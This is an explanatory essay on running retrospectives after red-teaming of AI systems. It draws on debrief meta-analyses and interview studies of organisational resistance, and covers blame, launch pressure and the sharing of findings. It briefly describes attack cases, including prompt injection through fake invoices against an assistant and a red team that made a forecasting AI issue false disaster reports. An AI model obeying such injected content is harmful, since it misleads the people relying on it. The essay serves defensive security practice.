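Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 separate samples from 31 studies of debriefs. They counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked out some lessons for themselves, aimed to improve rather than judge, discussed specific events, and used more than one source of information. This definition excluded private diaries and advice from a coach.

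On average, people and teams performed 0.67 standard deviations better with a debrief than without one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also describe this as a 25 percent improvement. That figure matches a change in the average participant's rank after a debrief, from doing better than 50 percent of people without one to doing better than about 75 percent. It doesn't mean that a blue team would catch 25 percent more attacks. Without three unusually large results, the effect falls to 0.54 standard deviations.

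Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for US child welfare agencies, the outcomes include knowledge, teamwork and attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, as well as performance. People can leave a meeting more confident without getting better at their work. In the 2013 analysis, the effect was 1.07 when somebody rated the performance and 0.58 when researchers measured it objectively, so a security team should judge its reviews by attacks detected rather than by surveying participants.

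| | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 31 | 61 |
| Average effect, in standard deviations | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Focusing on the team when the aim is a better team, or on the individual when the aim is a better individual | Helped | Helped |
| Recordings and similar aids | Little difference | Objective records helped |
| Who leads | Debriefs with a facilitator did better, but only two samples had none | Teams did best when they led their own reviews |
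| A fixed structure | Inconclusive | Helped in the military, made little difference in healthcare |

The two analyses seem to conflict on who should lead. The later one probably deserves more weight because it includes more studies, and the earlier result depends on just two samples without a facilitator. But the studies mostly covered teams reviewing their own work, while an AI retrospective brings together attackers, defenders and engineers who may disagree about what went wrong. A neutral chair is still useful for keeping order and settling disputes, as long as the chair lets the teams explain the events themselves.

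Both analyses also have weaknesses. Many of the studies in the 2013 analysis didn't assign people to debriefs at random, so the teams that held them might have improved anyway. Only 6 of its 46 samples came from real work, and the rest were from simulations. Those six had an average effect of 0.56, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

### How much carries over to AI security

The closest parallel to the trainees in the studies is a blue team that investigates a set of fake invoices, discusses how it did, and then faces a similar set. Objective records also seem likely to help security teams, because people remember alerts no better than they remember medical emergencies. Reviews don't have to be long, since the average debrief in the 2013 analysis took about 18 minutes.

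The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because most of the studies measured whether people got better at a task, whereas an AI retrospective is often supposed to change the system. The invented company's analysts could become excellent at spotting suspicious mailbox searches while the approval screen still hid salary data from the employees who used it. Attackers, unlike simulated patients, also change their methods.

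Timing is another open question. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) calls research on feedback after complex exercises "very scarce". Locked Shields, a large NATO exercise, gives participants brief feedback as soon as it ends, because delay weakens learning. Participants in Cyber Coalition, another NATO exercise, wait about a month for a detailed report. A company can do both by holding a ten-minute conversation on the last day of the test and the full replay once the logs are ready.

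#### Direct evidence from security

A short search turned up no controlled trial of retrospectives in security or AI red-teaming, though a longer search might find one, particularly for AI. The closest thing to a test took place at a financial organisation in Britain, where Grispos and colleagues added retrospectives to the response to real incidents. According to the summary in *I don't think we're there yet* (Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira, 2024), the retrospectives produced additional information, but the organisation didn't always use it effectively to improve security.

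*Learning from cyber security incidents* (Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira, 2023) screened 3,986 articles and found 30 relevant studies of how organisations learn from incidents. The studies described organisations that involved too few people, investigated causes superficially and did little to apply the lessons. None evaluated whether the resulting changes reduced later incidents. The review excluded training exercises, so it's indirect evidence about red-team tests, where learning may be easier because the attackers can explain what they did.

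A controlled trial would be hard to run. If retrospectives improved performance by 0.54 standard deviations, researchers would need about 55 teams with them and 55 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Few companies have 110 comparable teams, and most would be unwilling to have half of them skip retrospectives.

A single company can at least check whether each change had its intended effect. *Mining for Process Improvements* (2020) gives the example of a software team that finds one person makes most of its code changes, trains everyone in the relevant tool, and compares the number of contributors before and after. The invented company could likewise compare the share of fake invoices that analysts recognised before and after it rewrote their instructions. This wouldn't show what the meeting itself contributed, since someone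 might have rewritten the instructions anyway, but it would help identify actions that accomplished nothing.

### Red-teaming as a last formality

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives the best description of what can go wrong around AI tests. The researchers interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, universities and government projects. They found participants through social networks and asked them to suggest others. The main interviews were online and averaged 46 minutes. The researchers labelled recurring points in the transcripts and grouped them into themes.

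Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. At that stage, a serious finding threatens the launch date and a lot of finished work. One participant recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later.

Another red team tested AI software for weather forecasting. The team made it produce false disaster reports, and managers at first wondered whether these might work as social media promotion. Then the team got into the back end and paused the sensors that fed the system. By the participant's account, the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders couldn't repair the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture.

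Ren and colleagues call this *organisational resistance*, meaning that people oppose or delay a change needed to address a finding. They use *organisational inertia* for tests that find little because the organisation discourages a thorough search. For instance, a manager told one red team to skip attacks already described online, assuming the engineers would have fixed them. From the participant's account, it appears nobody had checked, so a retrospective would have had no results about these attacks to discuss.

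The third term, *organisational mediocracy*, covers companies that do just enough to satisfy a regulator. One participant, an engineer at an e-commerce platform, said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant, because regulators would go after the worst. Such a company could run its retrospectives smoothly and still leave most of the risk in place.

The study draws on accounts from a small group, more than half of whom had under a year's experience of red-teaming. Most of them tested for harmful content, such as false information or banned words, and the study wasn't about retrospectives. It can't show how common these problems are, in China or elsewhere. It is useful because it describes how the problems arise, and the same process is plausible at any company with a launch date.

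### From vague follow-up to written rules

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed what AI developers had disclosed about six early red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Testers found problematic behaviour in every exercise, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. The developers proposed or made repairs, often without giving details, and had no common standard for reporting whether the repairs worked. As a result, outsiders frequently couldn't tell whether anyone had dealt with the risks, though the developers may have done more than they disclosed.

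Feffer and colleagues responded with a list of questions for future exercises. The questions about follow-up cover who will make each repair, how the team will judge whether it worked, and what will happen if nobody makes it.

Since then, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance have published some answers, including retests and a named owner for each finding. The guidance is clearly better, but there is less evidence of improvement in practice. OpenAI's account of hardening Atlas, published almost two years after the 2024 paper, still gave no success rates.

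Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that an organisation has to track the issues it finds, rank them by risk, fix them, and check that the fixes don't cause new problems. Without this feedback loop, they write, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They present this as an argument rather than a finding, and they don't expect organisations to fix every risk.

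The argument seems right, except that a test that leads to no changes may still have been worthwhile if a bad result would have led to some. Suppose the invented company had decided beforehand to postpone a feature if more than 1 percent of attacks succeeded, and none did. The test would have been useful even though nothing changed. A test is performative if the company would have released the feature on the same day whatever the red team found. One way to check is to ask the product's manager, before the test, which result would delay the launch. If the manager can't name one, the testers could spend their time better elsewhere.

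### Blame and accountability

Patterson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 34 security practitioners at organisations operating in Britain and identified defensiveness as a barrier to learning. In NetSPI's experience, fear makes people hold back information, and research on performance appraisals cited by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli supports this. Raters also become less accurate when they know that an administrative decision depends on the result. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, from the US healthcare quality agency AHRQ, therefore advises teams to reinforce what went well and avoid blaming individuals for what didn't.

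An AI retrospective can avoid blame by staying separate from staff appraisals and describing decisions by role, such as "the analyst on duty". But a review without blame can also protect people who should answer for what they did. If a manager releases a feature knowing that the fix failed its retest, and employees' salaries leak, calling this a process failure hides the fact that the manager could have stopped the release. Those employees would have good reason to object.

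Much of this disagreement is about whether fear of punishment makes people more careful or just less willing to report mistakes. Punishing the analyst who misjudged the 14:06 alert would probably prevent few mistakes, because nobody chooses to misjudge an alert, and it would give the next analyst a reason to hide one. Releasing a feature with a known flaw is a choice, so the threat of punishment could well deter it. It therefore makes sense to treat honest mistakes as information, and to handle concealment and knowing breaches of the rules in a separate process run by different people. The company should explain this distinction before the test, when nobody knows whom it will affect.

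People can also be accountable for what they do next without being blamed for what went wrong. The owner of a finding has to fix the problem or explain the delay, no matter who caused it.

Under this arrangement, some careless people will escape consequences, and others will stay guarded anyway because they don't trust the boundary. The company also shouldn't promise complete confidentiality, since a court or regulator may be able to demand the notes.

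### Launch pressure

Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, which would address the problem of late testing. Engineers can change a design much more easily in its early stages, when they are also less attached to it. However, the system will change after an early test, so the company has to test again before release.

A company also has to leave enough time between the final test and the launch to fix what the test finds. The invented company plans to test contract sending in week 18 and release the feature in week 20, which leaves 14 days for repairs, but its last serious finding took 26 days to reach a verified fix. If the red team finds something similar, the company will have to delay the launch or release the feature with a known weakness, and everyone at the retrospective will know that the product team wants to release it.

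Testing in week 16 would leave 28 days. The engineers would have to finish the feature two weeks sooner, or the company would have to launch it two weeks later. Either is a drawback, and in a competitive market it may be a serious one. But the company can weigh it calmly while planning, which is harder in week 19 with a launch event booked.

Teams can also be too busy to learn. Patterson and colleagues describe a "capability trap" that earlier researchers identified, in which incident responders handle so many incidents that they have no time to make the improvements that would reduce the number. A company in this position may have to leave some minor alerts unexamined for a week while analysts improve the rules that generate them, and accept that it might miss something.

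### Hindsight

People who know how an attack ended tend to overestimate how easily anyone could have seen it coming. In the merged timeline of the invented test, the 14:06 alert appears between a fake invoice and an attempted leak, so it looks unmistakable. The analyst saw it in a queue of false alarms, without the other two entries.

Hindsight also leads to bad fixes. If the reviewers decide that the analyst should have escalated the alert, they will order more training, when the problem may be that the alert looks exactly like a harmless one. The company can check by putting the alert into an ordinary afternoon's queue and giving the queue to ten analysts who don't know the outcome. If only two of them escalate it, training one person won't help much. If nine do, the reviewers should find out what was different for the analyst on duty, such as a double shift.

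This takes time from ten analysts, none of whom can judge the same alert again without being influenced by having seen it before. A small blue team can't spare ten analysts, so it might ask two people from another department and treat their answers as a rough indication.

Written predictions take less effort. Before the test, each engineer writes down which controls they expect to hold and how confident they are. If the approval screen fails after everyone predicted it would hold, nobody can claim at the retrospective to have known it was weak, and the group can discuss why they trusted it. Wrong predictions cause some embarrassment, and people will hedge if they think mistakes will count against them.

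### Findings that nobody can fix

Naming an owner doesn't help if the owner can't make the change. *Learning in the Large* (Dingsøyr, Mikalsen et al., 2018) analysed retrospective reports from one large software project and counted 109 issues and 36 action items. One action can address several issues, so these counts don't prove that the project ignored two thirds of its problems. It is more revealing that most issues concerned learning and improvement within a single team. People naturally discuss what they can change themselves, but many AI weaknesses involve more than one team, such as when designers shorten an approval screen without asking security.

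Patterson and colleagues call it *single-loop learning* when people correct only the immediate error, and *double-loop learning* when they also change the process that allowed it. The ECB expects firms to do both. Changing the process usually requires someone with authority over more than one team.

The invented company could therefore invite a manager with such authority to the last half hour of the retrospective, after the technical discussion. That manager can immediately assign work across teams or openly decline to. However, people may speak less freely with the manager present. Such managers are also busy, so the teams should bring them only the two or three findings that no team can fix alone.

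Deeper repairs take more time and money, and some aren't worth it. A company doesn't need to redesign its approval process over one spelling mistake on a screen. But if every action from the past year was a single-loop repair, the reviews have probably been too shallow.

### Secrecy and sharing

*SoK* (2026), a review of what influences responses to security incidents, links organisations' difficulty in learning from incidents to a culture of little sharing and collaboration. The review is mainly about conventional incidents, but the problem may be worse in AI because many companies build on the same few models. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a flaw in one AI system may carry over to others. If the invented company keeps its fake invoices secret, a hundred other customers of the same supplier may have to discover the weakness themselves, some of them when criminals exploit it.

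The argument against sharing is that people who couldn't have written a working attack can copy one in seconds. Feffer and colleagues found that developers had published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises. The researchers also recognise the worry that publishing could inspire attackers. One developer, however, released a full set of 38,961 attacks so that others could test their models. This helps attackers as well as defenders who have the staff to use it.

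In conventional security, researchers often report a flaw to the vendor first and publish after the vendor fixes it. Prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so a company that waits for a complete fix may never publish. A set deadline works better, perhaps with an extension if the vendor is making progress.

Companies also don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The case for sharing depends on who can use the information to defend themselves, and different people need different amounts of it:

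| Who | What the invented company could share | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supplier | The working emails, model version and success rates | The supplier may be slow to act |
| Other companies with similar assistants | The type of attack, and a warning about approval screens that hide the message | A skilled attacker could work out the rest |
| The public | Which attack classes the team tested and which it didn't, and what the test cost | Attackers learn where nobody has looked |

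Feffer and colleagues consider cost figures relatively safe to publish and useful to outsiders planning their own tests. They also want reports to identify significant risks that the testers knowingly did not test. The company might reasonably wait until after the week 2 test to publish the gap in its testing of shared documents.

Majumdar and colleagues propose shared centres that would receive AI flaw reports in a standard form and pass them on to whoever needs them. A developer could, for example, subscribe to every report tagged with the name of its model. The proposal also includes legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. A centre would spare small companies from working out whom to warn. But its large collection of working attacks would make it an attractive target, so it would need funding for security as well as staff.

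### Teams that grade their own work

People who built a system have reasons to think well of it. Feffer and colleagues warn that an internal red team may never recommend blocking a release, because doing so would conflict with its interests. An external team may be more willing to recommend it, but often has no power to block the release.

The interviews by Ren and colleagues show that red teamers can be junior to the engineers whose work they test, and outnumbered by them. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. In another organisation, the whole red team was four part-time interns. An intern seems unlikely to tell a room of senior engineers that their fix doesn't work, even if the chair invites comments. Working closely with developers can also make attacks predictable. One participant said that red teamers who knew how a model had been trained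 tended to look for faults that followed from the training, and became less creative.

Having someone else certify repairs is compatible with the evidence that teams learn best when they lead their own reviews, because learning from a test and certifying a repair are different jobs. The teams at the invented company should explain for themselves why the approval screen failed, because they know the system and will have to change how they work. Someone else should decide whether the new screen is good enough.

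An outside review, such as METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, can supply some of that independence. But it costs money, and the reviewers need access to confidential logs and time to learn how the system works. A paid reviewer may also want to be hired again, which makes them less independent. Changing reviewers every year or two reduces this problem, but the company then has to pay each new reviewer to learn the system.

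Independent review achieves little if the company can quietly ignore the result. Feffer and colleagues suggest combining internal and external testers and requiring disclosure of what they recommended and what the company did about it. As a modest version of this, a small company could have the outside reviewer send the recommendations to the directors as well as the product team, and require the directors to reply in writing before the launch. The directors could still reject the advice, but their reply would show that they had seen it.
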